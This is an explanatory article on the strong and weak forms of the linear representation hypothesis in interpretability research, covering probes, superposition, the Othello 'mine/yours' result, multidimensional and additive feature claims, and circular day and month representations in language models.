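# Strong and weak forms of the linear representation hypothesis, and whether subspaces absorb the counterexamples

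## What it means for a network to represent something as a direction

The linear representation hypothesis holds that artificial neural networks encode a property of the input, such as the language of a sentence, as a direction in the space of numbers they compute internally. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) describes it as a key assumption of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts people can understand. Researchers use the name for claims of different strength, from "every property has its own direction" to "some properties do".

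### Activation vectors, features and directions

A neural network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and applies a simple non-linear function to the results. For example, a layer might receive (1, 3), compute 2×1 − 3 = −1 and 1 + 3 = 4, and replace negative numbers with zero to output (0, 4). A language model performs such steps for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The list of numbers for one token at one layer is called an activation vector. Real activation vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two or three are enough to show the geometry.

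A feature is a property of the input, or an intermediate variable, that the network represents. For example, the feature might be "this text is French", with a French sentence producing the activation vector (3, 4) and an English one producing (1, 1). A direction is a vector of length one, such as (0.6, 0.8). The dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results, measures how far an activation vector extends along that direction. It is 0.6×3 + 0.8×4 = 5 for the French sentence and 1.4 for the English one. If the network represents Frenchness as this direction, these dot products are the feature's strength in each sentence.

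Some properties take more than one number to describe. A place on a map has an east–west and a north–south coordinate, so a network might store the place 3 units east and 2 units north as (3, 2, 0). All vectors of the form (a, b, 0) form a plane through the origin of three-dimensional space. This plane is a subspace because adding two vectors in it, or multiplying one by a number, always gives another vector in the plane. A line through the origin is a one-dimensional subspace.

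A linear probe predicts a property of the input from its activation vector. Researchers run the network on labeled examples, save the activation vector x for each, and fit weights w and a constant b so that w · x + b is positive for French text and negative for the rest. With w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −3, the French vector above scores 2 and the English one −1.6, so the probe classifies both correctly.

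High probe accuracy shows only that a linear readout can recover the property. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, passed two known variables through random, untrained networks. Once the networks were about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly. But the activation vectors formed a curved arrangement, and at a width of 1,024 the variables accounted linearly for only about a fifth of the variation in them. The figure was more than 99% in a network trained to output the variables under a penalty on large weights.

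A probe also does not show that the network uses what the probe finds. Researchers test this with an intervention, in which they edit the activation vector in the middle of a run and check whether the output changes as predicted. Adding 4 × (0.6, 0.8) to the English vector (1, 1) gives (3.4, 4.2), which the probe above scores at 2.4, on the French side. If the direction carries the feature and later layers depend on it, the model should continue as though the text had been French.

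### From word arithmetic to *Toy Models*

Much of the idea's appeal comes from word vectors, the lists of numbers a language model uses to encode single words. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave a result very close to the vector for "queen". As a two-dimensional example, suppose man is (1, 1), woman is (1, 3), king is (4, 1) and queen is (4, 3). Then king − man + woman = (4, 3), which is queen. The first coordinate works as a royalty direction and the second as a gender direction, so adding the same vector, (0, 2), takes man to woman and king to queen.

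Real word vectors are much less tidy. The same method answered almost 40% of the syntactic analogy questions that Mikolov and colleagues set, which was impressive in 2013 but still left most of them wrong. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) cite GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors that scored 75% on one collection of analogies and under 30% on a larger one. The test also conflates two patterns, as Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) pointed out in *Analogies minus analogy test*. The arrows from countries to cities may all point roughly the same way, even for mismatched pairs such as France and London, or a regular step may link each country to its own capital. When the researchers measured the two separately, they still found that several popular sets of word vectors encode linguistic regularities.

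The hypothesis took its current form in 2022, when Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, defined a representation as linear if features correspond to directions in activation space. Each feature *i* has a direction W<sub>i</sub>, and when several features are present with strengths x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> and so on, the activation vector is the sum

x<sub>1</sub>W<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>W<sub>2</sub> + …

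With W<sub>1</sub> = (0.6, 0.8) at strength 2 and W<sub>2</sub> = (−0.8, 0.6) at strength 1, the sum is (0.4, 2.2). Taking the dot product with each direction recovers the strengths 2 and 1 exactly, because the two directions are perpendicular. The definition concerns only the step from features to activation vectors, so a feature such as "this text is French" may have a direction even if it is a very complicated function of the letters in the text. Lee and colleagues credit this paper with making the phrase popular, and count two new papers using it in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

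A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but language models appear to represent far more properties than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues explored superposition as an explanation, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly at right angles. The number of such directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Their toy networks had two dimensions for five features, and when each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks learned to arrange all five as the points of a pentagon.

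The pentagon also shows why the scheme works only if few features are active at once. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the dot products with the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A later layer can subtract a small amount from each and set negative numbers to zero, leaving only the first feature. If the first and third features are both active at strength 1, the dot product is 0.19 for each of them but 0.62 for the second, which is inactive.

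Elhage and colleagues had reasons to expect linear codes. Most of a network's computation consists of weighted sums, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in one step, whereas a non-linear code needs unpacking first. They did construct a non-linear code for comparison. It packs two numbers x and y, each between 0 and 1, into a single number

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z,

where Z is a whole number and the brackets mean "round down". With Z = 10, x = 0.72 and y = 0.35, t comes to 0.735. The first decimal place holds x, coarsely, and the remaining digits hold y. No linear function of t recovers both. The authors doubted that networks use such codes widely, since gradient descent, the usual training procedure, would probably struggle to find them, and packing and unpacking would take up neurons.

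They also remarked that even these examples "can be seen as linear representations with more exotic features". The number t varies along a single direction, so the representation is linear again if the feature is t itself, a quantity with x in its first digit and y in the rest. Whether a network's code counts as linear thus depends on what one takes the features to be. They said so explicitly but did not settle on a definition of a feature. They considered three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned toward the last without committing to it.

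### Black and white, or mine and yours

Othello is a board game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 grid, and a move flips any opposing discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model to predict legal next moves from lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. Non-linear probes could recover from the activation vectors whether each square was black, white or empty, but linear probes did poorly. Interventions guided by the non-linear probes changed the model's moves as predicted, so the model evidently represented the board, and this representation looked like a counterexample to the hypothesis.

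Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network but changed the labels. They trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine" (a disc of the player whose turn it is), "yours" (a disc of the opponent) or empty, instead of black, white or empty. Across the network's layers, linear probes for the black and white labels were between 62% and 75% accurate, while always guessing the most likely state of each square gives 61.8%. Accuracy with the new labels started at 90.9% and reached 99.6%, slightly above the 98.7% of the best non-linear probe for black and white.

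A two-dimensional example shows why changing the labels can matter so much. Let the first coordinate be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let the second be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Black discs then sit at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each color occupies two opposite corners of a square, so no straight line can separate black from white. A non-linear probe can always recover the color by multiplying the coordinates, while a linear probe can distinguish "mine" from "yours" using the first coordinate alone.

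Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, repeated the comparison on the released network and got 74.5% for the black-and-white linear probe and 98.6% for the mine-and-yours probe. Garg also found that one could predict the board with about 80% accuracy without working out any flips, using facts such as which squares have been played, by whom and how long ago. So the black-and-white probe's score, though well above a blind guess, gives no evidence that the network computes flips, whereas the mine-and-yours probe scores well above 80%. Random features do not explain the mine-and-yours probe's success either, since a linear probe on a randomly initialized network scored at most 37% in the tests by Nanda and colleagues.

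A prior conjecture and experiments on the network both count against the suspicion that the new labels were chosen to rescue the hypothesis. Chris Olah, a member of the team behind the 2022 definition, had argued before the result was known that the network might represent the board linearly under some other set of features, even though the evidence available then pointed the other way. The new directions can also be used to edit the network's internal board. Nanda and colleagues took 1,000 game positions and tried to change the color of a disc in that board by adding the "mine" or "yours" vector at each layer. They compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it. The earlier non-linear method, which needs several rounds of optimization per edit, averaged 0.12. Some of the network's components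 also attend only to one player's moves, every other turn, as one would expect if the network tracks discs as "mine" or "yours".

The difficulty is general and extends beyond this small network and its artificial task. Nanda and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary network that computes gravity and contains a neuron whose output is the square of the distance between two objects. At distances 1, 2 and 3, the neuron outputs 1, 4 and 9. It represents squared distance linearly and distance non-linearly, and Newton's law uses the square. We therefore have to specify the feature when we say whether a representation is linear. Whether the freedom to rename features makes the hypothesis untestable is a separate question.

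### What rests on the hypothesis

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks in the activation vectors of Google's Gemini models. This line of work led to probes in the versions of Gemini that the public uses. The simplest kind tested takes the dot product of one weight vector with the activation vector at every token and averages the results, which can succeed only if the property has a linear readout. The best designs apply a small non-linear network first, so they assume less about how the model represents the property.

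Steering is a form of intervention in which developers add a feature's vector to control a model's behavior. Lee and colleagues give the example of a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which made the model write about the bridge when researchers amplified it. Steering assumes that adding the vector adds the feature, and that a longer vector adds more of it.

The bridge feature was found with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to approximate activation vectors as sums of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of strengths z, nearly all zero, and its decoder multiplies each strength by the matching dictionary vector and adds the results to approximate x. For example, the vector (0.62, 1.90) is twice the second of the pentagon's five directions, so a well-trained SAE with those directions as its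 dictionary would return strengths close to (0, 2, 0, 0, 0). *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. An SAE is designed to express activation vectors as sums of scaled directions, so getting such a sum from it is weak evidence that the network is built that way.

If the hypothesis fails for a given model, layer and feature, results obtained with these methods still stand as observations, but Lee and colleagues note that the case for using a linear method there is weaker. How much interpretability work would have to change depends on which part of the hypothesis fails. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah expected most of this work to adapt easily to features that take up several dimensions. He thought features that did not add and scale would be far more disruptive and would reopen basic questions, such as how to think about a network's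 weights.

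## Choosing which linear claim to test

Researchers can call a version of the hypothesis strong or weak because of its coverage or its form. Coverage is whether all features are linear or only some. Form is whether a linear feature must be a single direction, may occupy a larger subspace, or need only add and scale. A claim can be strong in one respect and weak in the other, so a result that refutes one combination may not refute another.

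### All features or some of them

In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) distinguished two readings of "networks represent features as directions". The weak reading is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, and the strong reading is that all or the vast majority are. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, though its weak version requires only that some features be approximately directions.

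Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thought that considerable evidence supported the weak version and that the strong version was much more speculative. The evidence for the weak version does not extend to the strong one. Researchers have found many directions for properties such as sentiment or language, but they chose properties they could name and used methods designed to find directions, so their results provide little evidence about features nobody has looked for.

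In Smith's strong version, the "vast majority" of features are directions, so a single exception doesn't refute it. Refuting it requires counting features, which is hard. Smith imagines a model that represents three colors and three shapes. One can count six features, or nine combinations such as "red circle". If the model also had one non-linear feature, that feature would be one of seven on the first count and one of ten on the second. Lee and colleagues omit "vast majority" when they restate the strong version, so a single counterexample would refute their version. They also argue that the weak version is hard to refute.

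Different research plans depend on different versions of the hypothesis. SAEs can be useful even if only the weak version holds. Some researchers have proposed listing all of a model's features and checking whether each is safe, which makes sense only if the strong version is true. This plan also assumes that people can understand each feature by itself, which Smith treats as a separate hypothesis. For example, a network might use a direction to count the steps of some internal procedure, and that direction could correspond to nothing in the text.

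Smith adds, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system may follow a rule without representing it explicitly. A chess network could move its knights legally because many small circuits together produce that behavior, even if no variable encodes the rule. If a feature is something the network represents, this rule is not a feature, so the example does not refute the claim that all features are directions. But listing the network's features would still not be enough to understand it.

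### One direction or several dimensions

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, divide the usual hypothesis into two parts: each representation lies along a line, and an activation vector is the sum of a few such representations. They dispute only the first part. Their one-dimensional superposition hypothesis restates the sum from *Toy Models of Superposition*:

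x(t) = f<sub>1</sub>(t)v<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>(t)v<sub>2</sub> + …

Here x(t) is the activation vector for text t, and the number f<sub>i</sub>(t) is the strength of feature *i*. This combines the one-direction claim with superposition, where the dot product of any two directions v<sub>i</sub> stays within a small limit δ.

Their multidimensional version replaces each number with a short list of numbers and each vector with a matrix:

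x(t) = V<sub>1</sub>f<sub>1</sub>(t) + V<sub>2</sub>f<sub>2</sub>(t) + …

The columns of V<sub>i</sub> span the subspace for feature *i*. For a place on a map, the columns might be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so the list (3, 2) contributes (3, 2, 0). If the text is also in French, and the French feature has strength 4 along (0, 0, 1), the activation vector is (3, 2, 4). The limit δ now applies to every pair of unit vectors with one from each of two different subspaces.

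Engels and colleagues also require each feature to be irreducible. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits them into two groups that vary independently or are never active together. If latitude and longitude vary independently, map position is two one-dimensional features. Dog breeds with one direction each also split, because they are never active together. A point on the unit circle doesn't split, because its coordinates constrain each other. If the first is 0.6, the second can only be 0.8 or −0.8.

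Engels and colleagues call this second hypothesis a stricter version of the first. This sounds backwards, because a plane has more room than a line. But one can always write a position in a plane as two coordinates, for example

(3, 2, 0) = 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 0).

Any activation vector that fits the second formula also fits the first, with each coordinate counted as a feature. The second formula allows fewer arrangements because it requires dependent coordinates to be grouped in one feature, while the first sets no limit on how strongly its numbers depend on one another.

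A plane can still refute the one-direction claim, even though the remark is correct about the formulas. Suppose the network places the months on a circle and later layers use the angle. Two directions span the plane containing the circle, but neither is the feature "month". This refutes the one-direction claim if the feature is the month, but not if the two coordinates count as the features.

There are reasons for either choice. In Anthropic's July 2024 update, Olah thought that any multidimensional feature could probably be described as a set of one-dimensional ones, but he preferred the multidimensional description where the representation is continuous, for example if "midnight on Tuesday" lay between Tuesday and Wednesday. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) keeps single-direction features as the basic units. It accepts that curves and surfaces exist but requires that they can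 be reconstructed from those units. Experiments are needed to determine whether this works for circles.

The first formula holds for any network unless the features are restricted. Any activation vector is a sum of its own entries times the coordinate directions, so the formula is satisfied if each neuron's output counts as a feature. It becomes testable when only a few features may be active at once, or when the researcher names the features beforehand. Similarly, the subspace claim needs a maximum dimension, because the whole space is itself a subspace and contains every feature.

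### Addition and scaling

Olah wrote that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* had conflated two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. The Anthropic team had come to use "linear representation" for the second alone. It has two conditions, which Olah called composition as addition and intensity as scaling. If r(p) is the vector for a feature value p, such as "Tuesday", at intensity 1, and q is a value of another feature, they are

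r(p and q) = r(p) + r(q)

r(p at intensity s) = s × r(p)

Together, these two conditions make up the additive claim. Olah considered a third, that features be "almost linearly readable", meaning that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity up to some noise. This follows from the first two conditions for one-dimensional features whose directions are far enough apart. It might need to be a separate requirement for multidimensional features, but Olah was unsure how to formalize it and whether it belonged in the definition.

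Olah considered linearity the deeper of the two claims because most of the evidence and the methods depend on it. A probe for "Tuesday", or a vector that steers a model toward it, involves one fixed value, which still has a direction even if the days together fill a plane. Researchers also need features to add in order to study a layer's weights one feature at a time. If the layer's input is the sum of feature vectors a and b, and W is the weight matrix, then W(a + b) = Wa + Wb, so the effect on the two features together is the sum of the effects on each.

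Scaling restricts the shape of a feature manifold, the curve or surface formed by a feature's possible values. Suppose a month sits at (0.6, 0.8) on a circle. At half intensity it must be at (0.3, 0.4), and at zero intensity at the origin. Changing the intensity therefore moves the month along a ray from the origin. Different months must lie on different rays, because scaling one month would otherwise produce another. (If the layer adds a constant vector, the rays start at that vector instead.)

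Some manifolds in language models appear to have this shape. Engels and colleagues noticed that the radius of their circles of days, months and years varied with an "intensity" direction, and suggested that the full structure is best thought of as a cone. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies how a model counts the characters in a line of text. The paper projects the activation vector into a subspace that contains a curve of possible counts, then takes the nearest point on the curve as the model's estimate and the length of the projected vector as its confidence.

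A feature can also lie along a single direction and fail to scale. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes directions that appear to hold the cosine of an angle. Doubling a cosine of 0.4 gives 0.8, which belongs to a different angle, and doubling 0.8 gives 1.6, which is not the cosine of any angle. The researchers believed that such features might conflict with mathematical linearity or be an exception to it. Whether they do again depends on how the feature is defined. The network stores the feature linearly if it is the cosine itself, but if it is a particular angle that can be present more or less intensely, scaling the vector changes the angle and breaks the scaling condition.

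*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) adds the condition that a multidimensional feature's values and directions must correspond one to one and continuously. If the values fill an interval, such as the years from 1900 to 2000, the directions must form an unbroken curve that never meets itself. The additive claim alone would allow the directions to jump from one year to the next.

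### Which claims imply which

The one-direction claim is the strongest of the three forms. If every feature has one direction, the subspace claim holds with a maximum dimension of one. If the vectors also sum as in the first formula, and each coefficient measures intensity, the additive claim holds too. The sum has to be stated as a separate condition because two features can each have a direction without adding. For example, a network could represent feature A as (1, 0, 0), feature B as (0, 1, 0), and the two together as (0, 0, 1) instead of (1, 1, 0).

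None of the reverse implications holds. A circle whose radius represents intensity can satisfy both the additive claim and a two-dimensional subspace claim while violating the one-direction claim. A code that stores the number n as (n, 0) satisfies the subspace claim because it stays on a line, but doubling the vector for 1 gives the vector for 2. The onion representation has the same problem because it stores a token's position by magnitude.

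The additive claim also sets no limit on dimension. A curve can twist through 50 dimensions while each of its points lies on its own ray. Olah suspected that real manifolds may be more convoluted than the values they represent require. The vectors to neighboring points on a simple circle are nearly parallel, and a network might need to separate them more sharply. In that case, a circle in the two dimensions with the most variation could be only part of the representation, and apparent noise in the other dimensions might matter.

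If all features have a given form, then some do, but coverage adds no implications between different forms. For example, if every feature in a network is an irreducible plane, the subspace claim holds for all features, yet no feature is a single direction. If a network has a thousand features that are directions and one that neither adds nor scales, the claim that some features are directions holds, but the additive claim for all features is false.

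Storing features linearly does not guarantee that they can be read linearly. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, treat these as two hypotheses. The first is that activation vectors are sums of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a feature's value. The second is that each feature has a probe vector whose dot product with the activation vector gives the feature's value to within an error ε. They ask how many dimensions a layer needs to store m features if at most k are active at once. A number proportional to k log(m/k) is enough if the readout may be non-linear, but the requirement grows roughly as k² if it must be linear. With k = 100, that is the difference between 100 and 10,000 dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

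The square comes from interference. If k features are active, each adds a small error to the readout of every other. To keep the total below ε, each error should be about ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions typically have dot products of about 1/√d, so d has to be around k²/ε², times a factor that grows with the logarithm of m. Garg and colleagues prove that no other arrangement needs far fewer dimensions, even if each probe has a non-linear activation function and a constant. Both kinds of readout still allow exponentially many features. A failed linear probe does not by itself refute the additive claim, since the feature may be stored linearly in a space too crowded for a linear readout. A successful probe does not establish linear storage either, as Kutluozen and colleagues showed with untrained networks.

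A linear readout can work even when feature directions are not perpendicular. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8). A text with cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 1 gives the vector (2.6, 0.8). Its dot product with the probe vector (1, −0.75) is 2, the strength of cat, and its dot product with the probe vector (0, 1.25) is 1, the strength of happy. Each probe isolates one feature because it is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. Overlap between two directions is therefore not evidence against the claim that features add, although it would violate the near-orthogonality in the hypotheses of Engels and colleagues.

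The example also shows that a feature's probe vector and its own direction can differ. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that they are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers. Suppose one doubles the first coordinate of every activation vector and adjusts the next layer to compensate. A steering vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), while a probe vector (1, 1) must become (0.5, 1) to keep giving the same readings. The two agree only relative to a chosen inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles. The usual versions of the hypothesis don't require an inner product, but much of the evidence does, such as the angle between two features. In some parts of a network, such an angle is no evidence about the model because, as the paper points out, one can change it without changing the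 function that the network computes.

### Word pairs, probes and steering vectors

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, identify three notions of a linear concept:

- **Subspace:** the differences between paired words, such as queen − king and woman − man, all point the same way.
- **Measurement:** a linear probe gives the probability that the output has the concept, for instance that it is in French.
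- **Intervention:** adding a vector changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone.

Their "subspace" has one dimension, so all three notions are versions of the one-direction claim, not the subspace claim. In the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* (Veitch, 2023), Veitch recalls first asking whether the hypothesis was true and soon asking what it meant, because the three notions have no obvious connection.

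The connection comes from the last step of a language model. The model has a vector λ for the text so far and an output vector γ(y) for each word y, and the probability of y as the next word is proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)). The logarithm of the odds of "queen" against "king" is therefore

λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)).

If every female–male pair differs along the same direction, that direction works as a probe for all of them. For any single pair, the linearity of the log-odds follows from their formula, whatever the model has learned. The hypothesis adds that one direction works for every pair, which could be false.

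To intervene on gender, one adds a vector to λ. The vector should have a positive dot product with the gender direction, to make "queen" more likely than "king", and a dot product of zero with the directions of concepts that can vary independently of gender, such as English versus French, so that the odds between "king" and the French "roi" stay the same. This vector is generally not the gender direction itself, just as the probe for "cat" above is not the direction of "cat". Park and colleagues define an inner product under which independently variable concepts are perpendicular, and prove that it converts the probe direction into the steering vector. Training does not uniquely determine this inner product, so they estimate one from the output vectors of the whole vocabulary.

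They tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta. For 26 of them, the paired words differed along a common direction much more than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. Given the text "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was initially "king". As they added more of the male-to-female vector, "queen" became the most likely and "king" fell out of the top five. Most concepts were also nearly perpendicular under the estimated inner product, but Lee and colleagues note that later work weakened this evidence, since even random concepts can be nearly perpendicular in a space with so many dimensions.

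The theorems cover only the final layer, where the exponential formula applies, and Park and colleagues state that they do not address intermediate layers. Lee and colleagues point out that most probing and steering experiments work best in the middle of a network, so the theorems cannot justify them. The framework also applies only to concepts with two opposed values, such as "male or female", and so does not fit a concept like "the Golden Gate Bridge", which has no natural word pairs.

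Lee and colleagues warn against confusing decoding a feature with showing that the network uses it. A feature can be decodable even if the network doesn't use it, so researchers must choose which of the two to claim, along with the claim's coverage and form, before an observation can count for or against the hypothesis.

| Version | What it requires | Observation it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| One-direction claim | Every feature is one direction, with length as strength | One feature that the network represents and that no single direction captures |
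| Strong claim with Smith's "vast majority" | Nearly every feature is one direction | A large share of features that are not directions, under an agreed way of counting |
| Some-features claim | Some or many features are directions | No single exception; only a finding that few or no features are directions |
| Subspace claim, with maximum dimension k | Every feature lies in a subspace of at most k dimensions | A feature whose values need more than k dimensions |
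| Multidimensional hypothesis of Engels and colleagues | Activation vectors are sparse sums of irreducible features in nearly perpendicular subspaces | Irreducible features whose subspaces overlap by more than δ, or activation vectors that no such sum reproduces |
| Additive claim: addition | Two features together give the sum of their vectors | A combined vector that differs from the sum by more than noise |
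| Additive claim: scaling | Scaling a vector changes only intensity | A longer or shorter vector that stands for a different value |
| Olah's optional third condition | A linear function recovers each feature's intensity approximately | A feature whose intensity no linear function recovers within the stated noise |
| Park and colleagues: subspace | All word pairs for a concept differ along one direction | Pairs that share no direction, as with things and their parts |
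| Park and colleagues: measurement | One linear probe predicts the concept | A concept whose probability no single linear probe predicts |
| Park and colleagues: intervention | Adding one vector changes only the target concept | An added vector that leaves the target unchanged or alters independent concepts |

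## Testing whether days and months need more than one dimension

Days of the week are a promising candidate for a feature that no single direction captures, because Monday follows Sunday and a line cannot loop back to its start. Engels and colleagues searched for such features in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, and Mistral 7B, a larger model from Mistral AI. They found days and months arranged in circles, then tested whether models use such circles to answer calendar questions.

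### Scoring whether a feature splits

Two unrelated one-dimensional features also span a plane, so finding a plane does not show that a feature needs two dimensions. The feature must also be irreducible, meaning that it cannot be split into parts that vary independently or are never active together. Real data rarely meet this condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced the test for each kind of split with a score.

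The separability index measures how much the coordinates depend on each other. Take a flat cloud of points, rotate it by some angle, and call the two coordinates a and b. Their mutual information, I(a; b), is the number of bits one learns about b from being told a, and is zero if they are independent. The index is the smallest value that any rotation gives:

S = min I(a; b)

The test takes the minimum over rotations because badly chosen axes can make independent features look dependent. Suppose places are spread evenly over a square region, so that latitude and longitude vary independently. Coordinates measured along the diagonals depend on each other, because a place at the far end of one diagonal must be near the middle of the other. Rotating the axes back removes the dependence. Rotation can always remove the dependence in a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, but not in a circle. For seven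 equally common days at the corners of a regular heptagon, even the best rotation leaves 1.95 bits of mutual information.

The mixture index measures how much of the cloud fits into a thin strip:

M = max P( |v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²] )

Here f is a point of the cloud, v and c define a line, and P is the share of points that satisfy the inequality. These points lie in a strip around the line. With ε = 0.1, the strip extends on each side to a tenth of the cloud's root-mean-square distance from the line. If each dog breed has its own direction and a text activates one breed at a time, most points are at zero along any given breed's direction. A strip there contains nearly all the points, so the index is close to 1. On the ideal heptagon, a strip can contain at most two of the seven days, so the index is 2/7, or about 0.29.

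Engels and colleagues report that the weekday cloud in GPT-2 scored 0.95 bits on the separability index and 0.475 on the mixture index. On artificial clouds, they treated a score below 0.5 bits as a sign that a feature is separable, and the weekdays are above that. The mixture score is less clear. They judged an artificial cloud with 64% of its points in the strip to be a likely mixture and one with 18% an unlikely one, and the weekdays, at 47.5%, fall in between. Neither index has a fixed cutoff. The argument that weekdays need more than one dimension is that they scored better on both indices than typical clouds from the same model.

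### Searching a dictionary for circles

The candidates came from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Training penalizes an SAE for each dictionary vector it uses. With only two vectors for a circle, an SAE would need both for almost every point. If more are available, it should learn many vectors that point to different parts of the circle and use a few at a time. Engels and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data, where an SAE with two vectors used both on every point and one with ten spread them around the circle. Neighboring vectors on a circle point in similar directions, so grouping similar vectors should recover its plane.

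The search had three steps:

1. Group the dictionary vectors into clusters by cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two vectors.
2. Run activation vectors through the SAE and rebuild them using only one cluster's vectors, skipping any input that activates none of them.
3. Project the results onto their principal components, the perpendicular directions along which they vary most, and look for irreducible shapes by eye or with the two indices.

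In a trial, the procedure almost exactly recovered two artificial circles hidden in ten dimensions. The researchers then applied it to about 25,000 dictionary vectors from layer 7 of GPT-2, which they grouped into 1,000 clusters. They inspected roughly 500 clusters by hand and found the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, each arranged in order around a circle. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 of some 2,700 clusters and again found circles of days and months. "Weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday on the circle of days, and "winter" lay between December and January on the circle of months.

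Jake Mendel, then at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argued in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024) that the calendar order of the days was the interesting part of this result. He pointed out that the days could share a subspace, or have similar vectors, without being in that order. Superposition explains overlap between directions as a consequence of limited space, but it doesn't explain why Tuesday should be closer to Monday than Thursday is.

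Engels and colleagues also checked whether the indices matched their visual judgment. They averaged each index over several planes per cluster and ranked all 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by S × (1 − M). Days came 9th, months 28th and years 15th. A second ranking, based on each cluster's place in two separate lists, put them 8th, 105th and 12th. Days and years rank high either way, but the months' rank depends on how one combines the indices. The ranks don't show that the indices could have found the circles alone, since the researchers had already picked them out by hand.

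The circles were usually clearest in the second and third principal components, because the first was the intensity direction that turns the circle into a cone. A cone spans three dimensions, so the full weekday representation needs at least three, one more than the circle alone.

### Seven days on a circle and on a line

A small calculation shows what a circle makes easy. It is an illustration and not an argument that Engels and colleagues make. Put Monday at (1, 0) and each later day a seventh of a turn, about 51.4°, further around the unit circle. Tuesday is then at (0.623, 0.782), Wednesday at (−0.223, 0.975) and Saturday at (−0.223, −0.975). "Two days later" is a rotation by 102.9°, which sends

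(x, y) to (−0.223x − 0.975y, 0.975x − 0.223y).

This takes Monday to (−0.223, 0.975), which is Wednesday, and Saturday to (1, 0), which is Monday. The same four weights work for every starting day, including those where the week wraps around.

The days can be placed on a line, with Monday at 0 and Sunday at 6. An affine map, which multiplies by a number and adds a constant, sends t to at + b. With a = 1 and b = 1, it gives the next day for Monday through Saturday, but it sends Sunday to 7 instead of 0.

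No other arrangement of the days or choice of a and b works either. Each application of the map multiplies the difference between two days' positions by a, so seven applications multiply it by a⁷. Seven applications must also return every day to its starting point, so a⁷ = 1, and the only real solution is a = 1. The map therefore adds b each time. Returning after seven steps requires 7b = 0, so b = 0 and the map leaves every day where it started.

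If an affine map of a line, x ↦ ax + b, returns every point to its start after n steps, then aⁿ = 1, so a is 1 or −1. The map therefore either leaves every point where it is (a = 1) or flips the line around a point and returns every point to its start after two steps (a = −1). So no affine map of a line can cycle through seven distinct points.

The calculation doesn't prove that a network must use a circle, because the network's non-linear steps could subtract 7 whenever the result passes 6. A network could also give each day its own perpendicular direction and use a matrix that swaps the directions in order. That code would satisfy the one-direction claim if each day counts as a separate feature. But it would take seven dimensions instead of two, and it wouldn't explain the calendar order that the search found, because all the days would be equally far apart.

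### Editing the starting day

A model might contain a circle that has no effect on its answers. To check for this, Engels and colleagues used 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", one for each combination of seven starting days and delays of one to seven days. A similar set for months has 144 prompts. They tested Mistral 7B, GPT-2 and Meta's Llama 3 8B.

| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
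|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

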